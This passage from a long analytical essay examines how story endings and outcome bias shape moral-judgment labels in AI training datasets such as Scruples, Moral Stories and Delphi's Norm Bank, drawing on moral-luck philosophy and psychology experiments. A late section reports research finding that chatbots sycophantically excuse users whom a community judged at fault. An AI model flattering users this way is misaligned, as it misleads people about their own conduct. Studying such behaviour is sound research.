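| Nobes and Martin, second study | Partial eta squared | 11% | 7% | 55% |
| Nobes and colleagues, second experiment | Partial eta squared | 26% | 15% | 41% |

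The outcome affects punishment ratings most in every row but Cushman's, where it affects blame slightly more. The difference may come from the wording of the questions. Cushman asked how much blame a person "deserves", which people could take to mean blame for the harm. The later studies asked how blameworthy someone was for an action. A reckless driver who hits nobody is blameworthy for the driving but has caused no harm to be blamed for. Both research groups suggest this explanation, and Kneer and Skoczeń say it needs further study.

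Endings can affect ratings of wrongness more than Cushman's 3% suggests. His stories include people who set out to injure someone, so beliefs and desires account for most of the differences between ratings. In a set of stories about accidents, the same shift in ratings would account for a larger share of the differences. In both studies by Nobes and his co-authors, the ending affected wrongness somewhat more than blame. Raters for MM-SCALE judge how morally acceptable an action is, which most resembles Cushman's question about permissibility, but outcomes may still affect their labels.

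Using punishment ratings as a measure of how badly someone behaved would be a more serious mistake. When Cynthia hit only sticks, people gave her little or no punishment whether or not she had been negligent. A model trained on those labels could hardly learn that careless driving is worse than careful driving even when nobody dies. Merging punishment labels with wrongness labels would bring the same problem into a larger dataset, where it would be harder to find.

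## The two drivers: whether an ending should count in a moral rating

Kneer and Skoczeń ask which of two drivers is more to blame. Frank and Su are both driving to work, well rested, alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su reaches her office without incident. Kneer and Machery ask the same question about two careless drivers, Sally and John, who drive home after drinking the same amount. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John meets nobody.

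The view that Sally deserves more blame than John depends on resultant moral luck, the idea that people can deserve different moral assessments because of results they did not control. If that idea is right, a rater who scores Sally lower has made no mistake, and a developer who evens out the two labels makes them worse. If it is wrong, the gap between the labels is a bias. Experiments can measure the gap, but deciding what to do about it also requires a moral argument.

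The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams began the modern debate with two papers titled "Moral Luck", both first published in 1976. They were responding to what Kneer and Machery call the Control Principle, which says that people are morally responsible only for what they control. Most people rely on this principle when they forgive someone who broke a vase because a stranger pushed her.

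Nagel worried that the Control Principle is hard to stop applying. Sally did not control whether a child would be in the road, but she also did not choose the temperament that makes her reckless or the circumstances that tested it. If we ignore everything that luck contributed, very little remains to judge. Nagel thought that we do judge people by results, that doing so violates the Control Principle, and that we cannot comfortably give up either the practice or the principle. He did not conclude that results should count.

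Williams argued that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels a kind of regret that a bystander does not, and called it agent-regret. The driver's friends will try to console him, but they would think less of him if he put the death down to bad luck and felt no worse than anyone else. Killing the child is now part of what he has done. This is a good reason to think that results matter to the person who caused them, but a weaker reason to blame him, since the friends who expect him to feel terrible also tell him that it was not his fault.

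### Harm as a stand-in for bad intentions

The Control Principle gives a short argument that outcome effects are errors, but it doesn't explain why the feeling that outcomes matter morally is so persistent. Levy (2015) offers an explanation in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*. He describes two drivers who have both had too much to drink. Both skid on ice and slide into a tree, but one also hits a child playing in the snow.

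Levy starts from the widely held view that blame evolved to protect cooperation. A group benefits from identifying members who are likely to let it down again, and the best predictor of that is what they believed and wanted. Nobody can observe those directly, and people who do harm on purpose have reason to call it an accident. So, Levy suggests, we evolved to treat harm itself as a sign of bad intentions. This shortcut often works because people who cause harm often meant to. With the two drivers, however, we already know that their states of mind were the same, so the shortcut can only mislead us. We still feel that the driver who caused harm is more to blame, because the mental process behind that feeling isn't affected by what we know.

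Blaming the two drivers equally does not have to mean blaming them mildly. Levy thinks blame should follow the likely consequences of what someone did. If driving in that condition was likely to kill somebody, both drivers deserve the heavy blame that people reserve for Sally, and if a death was very unlikely, both deserve the lighter blame that people give John. A developer who accepts this argument should be as suspicious of lenient labels on lucky drivers as of harsh labels on unlucky ones.

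Levy admits that his account is speculative, and later evidence counts against part of it. Kneer and Machery asked 566 people about a mother whose child either drowned or came to no harm. Those who read about the drowning were no more likely to say that she had known or believed an accident would happen. The two groups did differ on how probable the accident had been and whether she should have realised it, much as readers of the flooded-farm story did. So the shortcut probably involves judgments of risk more than judgments of intention. That weakens Levy's explanation of the effect, but his argument that the effect is a mistake requires only that the ending reveal nothing more about the driver.

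### Rating both people side by side

If people are making an error when they let outcomes affect blame, they should stop once they can see that two cases differ only by luck. Kneer and Machery tested this with two mothers, Anna and Beth. Each is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub and leaves him for five minutes. Beth returns to find her son still standing there, while Anna finds hers dead in the bath.

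Among 196 people who each read about one mother, those who read about Anna gave harsher ratings of wrongness (d = 0.44), blame (0.39) and deserved punishment (0.79) than those who read about Beth. When another 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers, the effects fell to 0.16, 0.24 and 0.47. Most of these people gave Anna and Beth identical scores on everything, although over a third gave them different punishment ratings.

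Kneer and Machery repeated the comparison with 320 people and a story about a toymaker who does not test the paint he buys from a company that has had problems with lead. In the bad version, three children die of lead poisoning. Kneer and Skoczeń ran the same kind of comparison with the flooded farm in Experiment 2, with 84 participants, and with the driver who speeds through an intersection in Experiment 7.

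| Story | Same wrongness rating | Same blame rating | Same punishment rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and bath | 89% | 87% | 64% |
| Toymaker | 89% | 83% | 55% |
| Flooded farm | not asked | over 60% | 49% |
| Speeding driver | not asked | 86% | 48% |

People also endorse equal blame as a general principle. Kneer and Machery asked 121 participants, who had read no story beforehand, about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind and differ only in luck. About three quarters agreed the two are equally blameworthy, and just over half agreed they deserve equal punishment.

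Kneer and Machery explain why this points to a bias by comparing blame to grammar. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is a correct English sentence about a horse that someone raced past a barn, though it sounds like a mistake. A fluent speaker who rejects it misapplies rules she knows, and she can see this when she thinks about it. On this view, raters who blame Anna more than other raters blame Beth have made the same kind of slip, and they can see it by comparing the two mothers.

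Punishment is different because about half of people still assign different punishments when they see both cases. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the ordinary idea of deserved punishment depends on results, so an outcome effect on punishment is not in itself a bias. But the size of the effect may still reflect bias. For the flooded farm, it was 1.18 among people who read one ending and 0.63 among people who read both.

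### Where the inference can fail

The result looks cleaner in percentages than in averages. In the farm story, the effect on blame was still 0.49 when people saw both endings, down from 0.70. Kneer and Skoczeń call their evidence about blame tentative.

The minority who blame the unlucky person more may also believe that outcomes should count. Some of Kneer and Machery's data support this reading, although their paper suggests that the minority could be statistical noise. In the toymaker study, people who were less inclined to accept equal blame as a principle also tended to blame the two toymakers more unequally (r = −0.28), and the link was stronger for punishment (r = −0.54). Random answers would not produce this pattern, although people may have adjusted their stated principles to match the ratings they had just given. If some raters do believe that results should count, their labels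 reflect that standard rather than a slip, even if the majority disagrees with it.

The format could also have produced some of the agreement. Participants rated the two people one right after the other, in answer to a question that named both, and anyone who gave different scores must have wondered how to defend them. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a study by Teovanović and colleagues in which people rated ten decisions, then rated them again a week later with different outcomes. The inconsistency between the two sets of ratings was large and stable enough to serve as a reliable measure of outcome bias. Those ratings concerned the quality of decisions, so the result may not apply to blame. But it suggests that seeing both endings doesn't make people consistent unless they compare the two directly.

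Direct comparison may expose mistakes, as checking a sum does, but calling unequal blame a mistake assumes that equal blame is right. The ratings show only that most people chose equal blame. Kneer and Machery also argue that the philosophical puzzle largely disappears, because few people share the intuition that creates it. But Nagel's difficulty with the Control Principle does not depend on how many people share that intuition, and it would remain even if everyone rated Anna and Beth the same.

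### Compensation, punishment and results

The case for counting results is strongest when someone has to pay for the damage. Only Sally's accident leaves a bereaved family, and it seems fairer for her to bear the cost than for them to. American law works on this basis. The legal scholar Wittlin (2016) notes in *Hindsight Evidence* that a person who sues for negligence must have suffered some harm. A rater who says that Sally owes more than John is therefore answering correctly.

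Punishment is harder to justify in this way. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that it is sensitive to results because it has practical purposes beyond moral assessment, such as deterring other people and reforming or locking up offenders. But Sally and John took the same risk with the same disregard for it, so they seem equally in need of reform and equally likely to do it again. Levy also cites a large body of evidence that people's punishment judgments hardly respond to the need to deter others or lock up offenders. These purposes might justify a law that treats Sally more severely, for instance because a death is easier to detect than a drunken drive home, but they probably do not explain why raters want to punish her more.

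The remaining factor is the belief that Sally deserves more punishment because a child died, which is again resultant moral luck. The side-by-side studies show that many people hold this belief after reflection, so a developer who asks about punishment should expect it in the answers and cannot dismiss it as carelessness.

### An accident as evidence

Raters seldom know whether the two drivers were equally careful, though the argument so far has assumed that they do. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 American case, a police officer had shot a robbery suspect's driver as the man reached into his coat. A search found no weapon. Most of the appeals court judges thought this irrelevant to whether the officer had acted reasonably, since he could not have known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it might help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description.

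Bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. Wittlin argues that courts should use such evidence more often than they do. *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, by the philosopher Brian Hedden, gives two reasons why it can be rational to think an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened.

An outsider rarely has all the evidence that the person who was there had. A railway employee has seen the track, and a therapist has sat in the room with the patient. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. So if the train derailed, the employee had probably seen more signs of danger than a short summary can convey.

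Even someone who has all the evidence can be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines a person analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten part of a formula. One version of the formula puts the risk of cancer after exposure at 99.9%, and the other puts it at 0.1%. If she then learns that an exposed person got the cancer, she should lean towards the first version, because the outcome is evidence about what her original data support.

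How far an ending should move a rater is a matter of arithmetic. Wittlin uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a story doesn't say how carefully a driver drove. A reader assumes that one driver in ten is careless and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on a trip like this, and that the rest are careful and have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The odds that this driver is careless start at 1 to 9. A careless driver is ten times as likely to hit someone, so if the story ends that way, the odds become 10 to 9.

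| What the reader knows | Chance that the driver was careless | Estimated risk of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| No ending | 10% | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| The driver hit someone | 53% | 5.7 in 10,000 |
| The driver arrived safely | 10% | 1.9 in 10,000 |

One accident triples the driver's estimated risk and makes carelessness more likely than not. A safe arrival changes almost nothing, because careless drivers nearly always arrive safely too. When accidents are rare, a rational reader therefore lowers their rating of a driver who has one but barely changes their rating of a driver who arrives safely.

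Now suppose the story includes that the driver was careful and that the risk was 1 in 10,000. A reader who accepts this can't treat the accident as evidence of carelessness, and their estimate of the risk should stay the same. Any fall in the rating must have some other cause.

The same reasoning shows why a large shift is not proof of bias when the story gives no figure. If a reader's estimate before the ending is m, and s is the standard deviation of the reader's uncertainty about it, then the estimates after a bad and a good ending should differ by

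s² ÷ (m × (1 − m))

In Kneer and Machery's study, people put the chance of an accident in the bath at 59% on average if the boy drowned and at 47% if he did not. A reader who began at 54%, with an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, should show a gap of about 12 points. That much uncertainty may be reasonable.

A higher estimate of the risk does not always justify more blame. If Frank's brakes failed because of a hidden fault, the accident shows that his car was dangerous, but not that he should have known it. Kneer and Machery make this point against the evidence argument, because negligence depends on how things looked at the time. Hedden would answer that an accident can also be evidence of how things looked, since brakes that fail have often been making a noise. Whether the inference is fair depends on how often warning signs precede that kind of accident, and raters probably differ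 about this too.

The evidence argument also complicates the side-by-side results. A reader who sees both mothers knows that they did the same thing in the same situation, so she should assume that they ran the same risk and rate them equally. This holds whether or not it was rational for her to be swayed by a single ending. The two explanations differ on which rating should change: the lucky mother's should fall to match the unlucky mother's if the ending was fair evidence of a rare danger, while the unlucky mother's should rise if it was a distraction. The share of people who give equal ratings does not show which of these happened.

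### How much of the bias survives

Hedden calls his defence partial because people may raise their estimates by more than the evidence warrants, or for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as wanting a tidy explanation. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, restates Hedden's main points as two principles. He argues that psychologists have often already recognised these principles and designed and interpreted their studies accordingly, and he concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases.

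The experiments on decision quality support Gerken. Baron and Hershey gave students the same odds the decision maker had, and the students still rated decisions lower after a bad outcome. Hedden's argument cannot justify this, because it concerns how likely an event looked beforehand, which the students already knew.

His argument is stronger when applied to Fischhoff's history passages, which gave no odds. A post on the forum LessWrong, *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, argues that people who are unsure how confident they used to be should raise their estimate of that confidence once they learn that the event happened. If so, some of the shift among students whom Fischhoff asked to set the ending aside may have been reasonable rather than mistaken. How much was reasonable depends on how unsure the students were of their earlier opinion, which nobody measured.

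Hedden warns that efforts to remove hindsight bias, such as keeping the outcome from jurors, may be a mistake. This concern applies to moral labels when a story is vague, because a rater who never learns that the ladder broke loses evidence about how well Maria checked it. But a developer who writes the stories can usually describe how she checked it, which is more informative than the outcome.

### Predicting verdicts or correcting them

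A developer may not want to decide whether outcomes should count. Suppose an insurer wants to forecast how jurors will react to Sally's accident. The jurors will be affected by knowing that a child died, so a model that ignored the death would forecast badly, however sound its moral judgments. For this purpose, a label that reflects the outcome is accurate even if the rater was wrong to let it count. There is also a democratic argument for leaving labels alone. People disagree about whether luck should affect blame, and a developer who removes its effect from the labels replaces the raters' answer with the developer's own.

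However, people's answers depend on whether they compare the two drivers. Most people who compare Anna and Beth blame them equally, but when separate groups each judge only one driver, the groups assign different amounts of blame. A model trained on ratings of single endings learns the unequal pattern. That suits the insurer, whose jurors will hear about one accident, but it misrepresents what the same raters would say if they thought about both cases. Respecting the raters' opinions therefore doesn't settle which of those opinions the model should learn.

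How the model will be used matters even more. If John asks a chatbot whether it was wrong to drive home drunk, and mentions that nothing happened, a model that has learned the raters' habits will judge him more gently than it would judge Sally. That judgment may be a good forecast of what his friends would say, but it is bad advice about whether to do it again, because he won't know beforehand how the next drive will end. Any model that advises people before they act needs a standard that doesn't depend on the ending, so its developer has to correct the labels or collect different ones.

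### Which labels are faulty

Levy and Hedden would reject many of the same labels, even though they seem to be on opposite sides. Levy allows that harm can be useful evidence when we know little about someone's state of mind. Hedden's argument gives no reason to blame Sally more than John once we know that they took the same risk in the same state of mind. If a story includes the risk and the care the person took, both arguments imply that a harsher rating after a bad ending is faulty. If the story leaves those out, some difference in ratings is reasonable, and the label is faulty only to the extent that the rater overreacted. Maria's story falls in between, since it includes the check but not the chance that a sound-looking ladder will break.

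Someone who thinks results matter only for punishment and compensation would still want Sally and John to get the same blame label, but would accept different punishment labels. Someone who fully accepts resultant moral luck would accept different blame labels too, and would worry instead about a dataset that rated the two drivers equally.

If a developer only wants to predict verdicts, these labels are faulty when they come from the wrong people or the wrong setting, not when the ending influenced them. An example of the wrong setting is using side-by-side ratings to forecast the verdict of a jury that will hear about only one crash.

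## Scruples and Moral Stories: how endings enter moral datasets

A developer who needs thousands of labelled stories can collect ones that people have already told or pay people to write new ones. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI helped to do both in 2020. Scruples contains stories from Reddit and other users' verdicts on who was in the wrong. Moral Stories contains short stories that crowd workers wrote to illustrate moral rules. Both are old by the field's standards, but later researchers have built on Moral Stories and on verdicts from the same part of Reddit.

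Scruples takes its verdicts from Reddit, where people judge a story after reading how it ended. In Moral Stories, writers started with the verdict and made up an ending to fit it. An ending can therefore sway the verdict only in Scruples, but a model trained on either dataset may learn that good conduct and good endings go together.

Visible endings make outcome bias possible, but neither dataset measures it, because neither contains ratings of the same conduct with different endings.

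### How Reddit votes become labels

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts for *SCRUPLES* from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Readers vote by commenting with an abbreviation.

| Vote | Label | Who is in the wrong | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | AUTHOR | The author | 29.8% |
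| NTA | OTHER | Someone else in the story | 54.4% |
| ESH | EVERYBODY | Everyone | 4.8% |
| NAH | NOBODY | No one | 8.9% |
| INFO | INFO | The voter needs more information | 2.1% |

The shares come from 2,500 anecdotes that Lourie and colleagues set aside for developing their models. They used a program to find and count the abbreviations. It skipped replies to other comments, which makes the votes more independent, although voters could still read earlier comments before voting.

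The category with the most votes becomes the anecdote's label. If six people blame the author and two blame someone else, the label is AUTHOR. The dataset also keeps the counts, so a developer can train a model to predict that 75% of voters will blame the author. Lourie and colleagues prefer predicting the split because many of the stories divide people.

They also changed the last layer of their models to separate two kinds of doubt. When an ordinary classifier gives a 50% probability that the author is in the wrong, it could mean that voters will split evenly, or that they will all agree but the model cannot tell which way. The new layer produces a range of possible vote shares, narrow in the first case and wide in the second. If all the voters reacted to a bad ending in the same way, neither the original layer nor the new one would reveal it.

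The average anecdote has 19 votes, but the median is eight, because a few posts attract thousands. If the whole community would split evenly on a story, the split among eight random voters would typically be off by about 18 percentage points. A comparison between two posts could therefore easily miss an outcome effect or suggest one that isn't there.

Voters also answer a vaguer question than the raters in the experiments did. Calling someone an asshole can mean that the act was wrong, that the person deserves blame, or just that they seem unpleasant, so the experiments' effect sizes can't be assumed to apply to these votes.

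### What the voters know

In one anecdote from Scruples, a salesperson in an insurance company's uniform knocks at the narrator's door, carrying flyers. The narrator, who already has insurance, says "Sorry, not interested" before the man can speak and closes the door. The narrator thinks this saved them both time, but a friend thinks it was rude and that the man should at least have had the chance to introduce himself. All seven voters sided with the narrator.

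Voters learn that the author went about the day as usual afterwards and that a friend disapproved. If the author had added that the salesperson tripped on the steps as he turned away and broke his wrist, voters would have had an injury to consider as well as bad manners.

The friend's opinion came after the door had closed and isn't a harm, so it cannot have made closing the door any ruder. It may still be evidence of how rude that was, because a friend who has heard the story in person may know about a tone of voice that the author left out. Voters who take the friend's side could be drawing a reasonable inference or just going along with someone else's judgment, though in this case the friend persuaded nobody.

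Many posts probably include reactions like this, since people have more reason to ask strangers for a verdict when someone has objected to what they did. If so, the collection over-represents conduct that upset somebody relative to similar conduct that nobody objected to.

Hindsight bias can also affect a story before anyone votes on it, because the writer already knows the ending when choosing what to mention. Fischhoff's students rated a detail as more relevant when it fitted the ending they had read. Similarly, if Maria posted about her ladder after her neighbour's fall, she might mention a creak that had seemed unimportant when she checked it. Voters would then treat the creak as though it had been a clear warning.

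Lourie and colleagues did keep out one source of later information. Authors often edit their posts in response to comments, so the dataset uses the original text, which a bot on the forum saves. That text would not include an author's later note that everyone has reconciled, but it would still include anything that happened before the author first posted.

Shortening a story to a few words removes most, but not always all, of its ending. For a companion dataset called Dilemmas, Lourie and colleagues extracted the action from each post's title, paired actions at random, and asked crowd workers to pick the less ethical one in each of 10,000 pairs. In one pair, all five workers thought it was worse to ask a mother and grandmother to quiet a toddler in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

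Some of the verbs in these short descriptions refer to results. In the training data, actions described with "causing" were the less ethical choice 57 times and the more ethical choice 11 times. For "ruining", the counts were 92 and 18. For "lying", which describes conduct rather than a result, they were less lopsided, at 132 and 48. Someone who reads that a person ruined a party learns what happened to the party, but not whether the person meant to do it or could have foreseen it. The workers may have been right to assume the worst in most cases, but the descriptions gave them little information beyond the result.

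### Things done and things planned

Titles on r/AmItheAsshole begin with a tag, either AITA ("am I the a-hole") for something the author has done or WIBTA ("would I be the a-hole") for something the author is considering. Lourie and colleagues converted these tags to HISTORICAL and HYPOTHETICAL, and discarded posts about the forum itself.

The tags resemble a ready-made experiment on outcome effects. If Maria asks whether it would be wrong to lend her neighbour an old ladder, voters have to judge her without knowing what will happen. If she asks after he has fallen off it, they judge her knowing that he fell. The difference in how often voters blame the author under each tag may therefore look like the effect of knowing the ending.

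But the tags were not assigned at random, and the posts differ in more than their endings. People may ask about a plan because they already suspect it is wrong, and about a past act because someone complained. Voters can still talk an author out of a plan, so they may vote against it as a warning. An author who has already acted has more reason to tell the story defensively. HYPOTHETICAL posts can also contain endings, because someone asking whether to skip a sister's wedding will probably explain what the sister did last year. Any of these differences could hide a real outcome effect or create a false one.

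In the main text of their paper, Lourie and colleagues do not compare verdicts between the tags. Their data are public, so other researchers could do this, and could reduce the problem by matching posts about similar acts. But even two matched posts about a sister's wedding would describe different sisters and different weddings, so rewriting the ending of a single post would be a better test.

### Stories written to fit a verdict

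For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write roughly 14,000 stories, and kept 12,000 after checking them. Each worker chose a moral rule from a short list and wrote about someone who could follow or break it. Each story has seven sentences, including the rule, as in this slightly reworded example.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
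| Norm | Damaging someone else's property is against the law. |
| Situation | Dina and her brother Kim are playing baseball, and the ball lands in a neighbour's yard. |
| Intention | Kim wants the ball back. |
| Moral action | Kim leaves a note on the neighbour's door asking for it. |
| Moral consequence | The neighbour finds the note and brings the ball round that evening. |
| Immoral action | Kim cuts a hole in the fence, climbs through and takes the ball. |
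| Immoral consequence | The neighbour catches him and takes him home to tell his parents. |

A "moral consequence" is just the consequence of the moral action, and need not be moral itself.

Emelin and colleagues told workers to avoid words such as "cheat" in immoral actions and "kindly" in moral ones where possible, to keep a model from classifying actions by their vocabulary alone. But they also told workers that each consequence had to reflect whether the action followed the norm, which encouraged workers to put hints about the action's morality in the ending.

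The label comes from the writer, who composed each action to follow the rule or to break it. Moral Stories therefore doesn't show outcome bias in the usual sense. Kim's plan to cut the fence was already the immoral action before the writer decided that Kim would get caught.

A few stories break the pattern. In one, a police interrogator treats a terror suspect with respect, and the suspect refuses to talk. In the immoral version, the interrogator has the suspect waterboarded and the suspect agrees to tell everything, though the interrogator cannot tell whether the information is reliable. Such stories are rare enough that a classifier given the ending can usually distinguish a moral action from an immoral one.

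### How much the ending gives away

Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classifying text, to label actions as moral or immoral. They varied how much of the story it could read and tested it on three selections of stories. The first had norms unlike those in training. In the second, the actions contained few words typical of either label. In the third, the moral and immoral actions in each story had very similar wording.

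| What the classifier read | Unfamiliar norms | Few telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The test sets had about 2,000 actions each. On the set with similar wording, adding the consequence reduced mistakes from roughly 200 to roughly 20. Accuracy stayed at 98–99% when the classifier read only the action and its consequence, without the norm, situation or intention. Emelin and colleagues explain that workers tended to give moral actions happy endings and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the classifier could succeed by judging the mood of the ending. They did not test the ending without the action, so the figures do not show how well the ending alone would predict the label.

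Moral Stories also argues that this pattern arose naturally and is mostly true to life. The instructions probably contributed, since they required consequences to fit the norm. Whether the pattern is true to life depends on the kind of conduct. People who insult their colleagues usually do annoy them, and much of the dataset is about such everyday behaviour. But most careless drivers get home safely. If every story about careless driving ended in a crash, a model would learn to expect far more crashes than there are. It would also have little chance to learn that a crash can follow careful driving.

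Consequences are still worth including, because workers had to write likely effects, and anyone deciding what to do should think about those. Emelin and colleagues used predicted consequences to generate actions. One model drafts an action, another predicts its consequence, and a third revises the action with that consequence in mind. The method doesn't depend on hindsight because it uses only predictions. Human judges found that 89% of the resulting actions followed or broke the norm as intended, compared with 66% without these steps.

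These endings become a problem when a developer uses a model trained on them to judge real events, which include bad luck. In the stories, the consequence nearly always matches the quality of the action. The instructions discouraged cases like Maria's, in which she checks carefully and her neighbour still breaks a hip. How far a model applies the pattern to such a case depends on its training as well as on the labels.

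### Small changes that reverse the label

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, tested a classifier of this kind with contrast sets, which are test examples altered slightly to show what a model relies on. The classifier was based on RoBERTa and took the context, action and consequence as input. It classified 99.55% of the original test set correctly. Fitzgerald then changed a few words in 188 examples to reverse the correct label, and accuracy on these fell to 51.58%.

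The classifier's score of 52% suggests that it responded correctly to about half of the changes and probably wasn't guessing. If it had ignored the changes, it would have kept its old answers, and nearly all of them would now have been wrong. It did worst when Fitzgerald changed an object, such as swapping cigarettes for candy cigarettes, and got 6 of those 23 examples right. It did better on changes of setting, where it got 25 of 35 right.

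Some of the failures may have happened because the ending still fit the old label. In one original story, Todd cleans his sneakers when he is supposed to be getting ready for school, and he does badly on a test. In the revised version he is getting ready for a dance, so cleaning his sneakers becomes the moral action, but he dances badly. In another story, a judge congratulates the winners of an acting competition, and the revision changes them to witnesses at a murder trial. The action is now immoral, but the ending is still pleasant. A classifier that relied on the mood of the ending would get both revised stories wrong.

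Other changes would have helped a classifier that relied on endings. In one original story, Lori needs a rest from her stressful job, spends a few days at the beach and comes back refreshed. In the revised version, she leaves her newborn baby in its crib and returns to find it dead, so the ending gets worse along with the conduct. Because Fitzgerald sometimes changed the ending and sometimes didn't, we can't tell from the 52% how much the classifier depended on endings.

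Some of the new labels are also debatable. In one story, George calls an ambulance for a minor cut from a nail. Fitzgerald makes the nail rusty and labels the call moral. Many people would still say George should see a doctor rather than call an ambulance. If the classifier gave that answer, it was marked wrong for a reasonable judgment.

In a separate set of 227 examples, Fitzgerald kept the events unchanged but added a misleading verdict, such as saying that Sam behaves morally by shooting a man who took his parking space. Accuracy on these examples was 77%. The classifier evidently responds to approving and disapproving language wherever it appears, and writers are likely to put such language in endings.

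Emelin and colleagues trained their action classifier on each action with its own consequence. Fitzgerald writes that the training data paired every action with both the moral and the immoral consequence, which would mean that the consequence alone revealed nothing about the label. But Emelin and colleagues describe such pairings only for a different task, in which a model decides whether a consequence fits an action. The sizes of their training sets agree with this, with 40,000 examples for that task, or four per story, and 20,000 for classifying actions, or two per story.

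### The Norm Bank and Delphi

Moral Stories also became training data for Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments of everyday situations. Delphi first appeared in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The latest published version is Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025).

Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments that Jiang and colleagues assembled from four existing datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, which also supplied the norms for Moral Stories. Moral Stories contributes 144,000, Social Bias Frames 28,000, and ETHICS 21,000. Scruples is not one of the four, so its Reddit votes were not a named source for this version of Delphi.

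Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn the source data into questions and answers. The 12,000 stories yielded 144,000 judgments, or about 12 per story. A template can include the action and leave out the consequence, so using the dataset does not necessarily mean using its endings. Readers can check whether the endings were included by looking at the converted examples in the Norm Bank, which Jiang and colleagues provide to people who fill in a form.

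Delphi's answers match crowd workers' labels for 92.8% of test examples from the Norm Bank. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The last two descriptions include the person's purpose but not the result, though a reader may still assume that the child survived.

A model can score well on such a test and still have any bias the workers share, because the same kind of labels are used for training and testing. Jiang and colleagues recognise this problem. They compare their method to a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later argued that general principles should also correct those judgments, and Jiang and colleagues want future systems to combine the two approaches.

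Outcome effects are a good candidate for that kind of correction. A developer could look for labels that violate the principle of equal blame, which most of Kneer and Machery's participants endorsed.

### Reddit verdicts as a standard for newer models

The posts in Scruples stop in April 2019, but researchers have kept collecting verdicts from the same forum. They now often use these verdicts to test large language models rather than to train small classifiers.

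Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used the verdicts to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of a model's replies described the poster as not at fault.

Cheng and colleagues treat these answers as mistakes, which assumes that the community was right. If some posters were judged at fault mainly because things turned out badly, a model's answer excusing them might be a fair judgment of their conduct rather than flattery. Outcome bias is unlikely to explain most of the result, because Cheng and colleagues describe the posts as having a clear consensus and found a similar pattern without using Reddit votes. When they gave the models statements about harmful or irresponsible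 actions, the models endorsed 47% of them on average. But outcome bias could change the exact figure for the Reddit posts, and it could matter more if someone used the same votes to rank models with close scores.

Cheng and colleagues also used the votes in a later part of the study. They picked common conflicts in which the community had blamed the author, and asked 804 people to imagine themselves as the author. On a seven-point scale, those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves about two points more in the right than those who read a reply that agreed with the community. Whether the sycophantic reply changed people's minds for the worse depends on whether the community's verdict was right.

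Reported opinions, like that of the salesperson's critic, can affect models too. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made small changes to 2,939 posts from early 2025 and tested four models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding a sentence about other people blaming the narrator shifted the models' verdicts 4.3 percentage points towards blame. As with human voters, this could be a sensible response to new evidence or mere deference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each model with its own verdict on the original post, not with the Reddit vote, and they did not vary how the stories ended.

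Changing how a story was told had a larger effect. Retelling the posts in the first person without the forum's usual language changed 21.3% of verdicts, and third-person versions changed 27.3%. About 8% of verdicts changed when the models judged an identical post again, so noise explains some of the changes from retelling, but not most of them.

That result is a reason for caution about another test, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which compared models with the full distribution of votes instead of the majority verdict. The researchers collected posts from the second half of 2024 and had a language model retell them without the forum's language and structure, so that the models under test would be less likely to recognise them. They kept 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma, they compared the share of human judgments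 that the conduct was acceptable with the share of such judgments in a model's repeated answers.

The best single models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of models differed by 22. The error grew to about 30 points or more when people were almost evenly divided, partly because the models tended to give one answer, usually "acceptable".

But people had voted on the original posts, while the models judged the retold versions. Russo and colleagues meant the retellings to preserve the main elements of each story, and they probably kept most endings. If a retelling left out a friend's complaint or softened an injury, the model was judging a milder story than the original. Even a retelling that kept every event could have changed the model's verdict, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from the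 rewriting, and new human votes on the retold versions would show how much.

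## Dress codes and dog images: how the labelling task shapes the trained model

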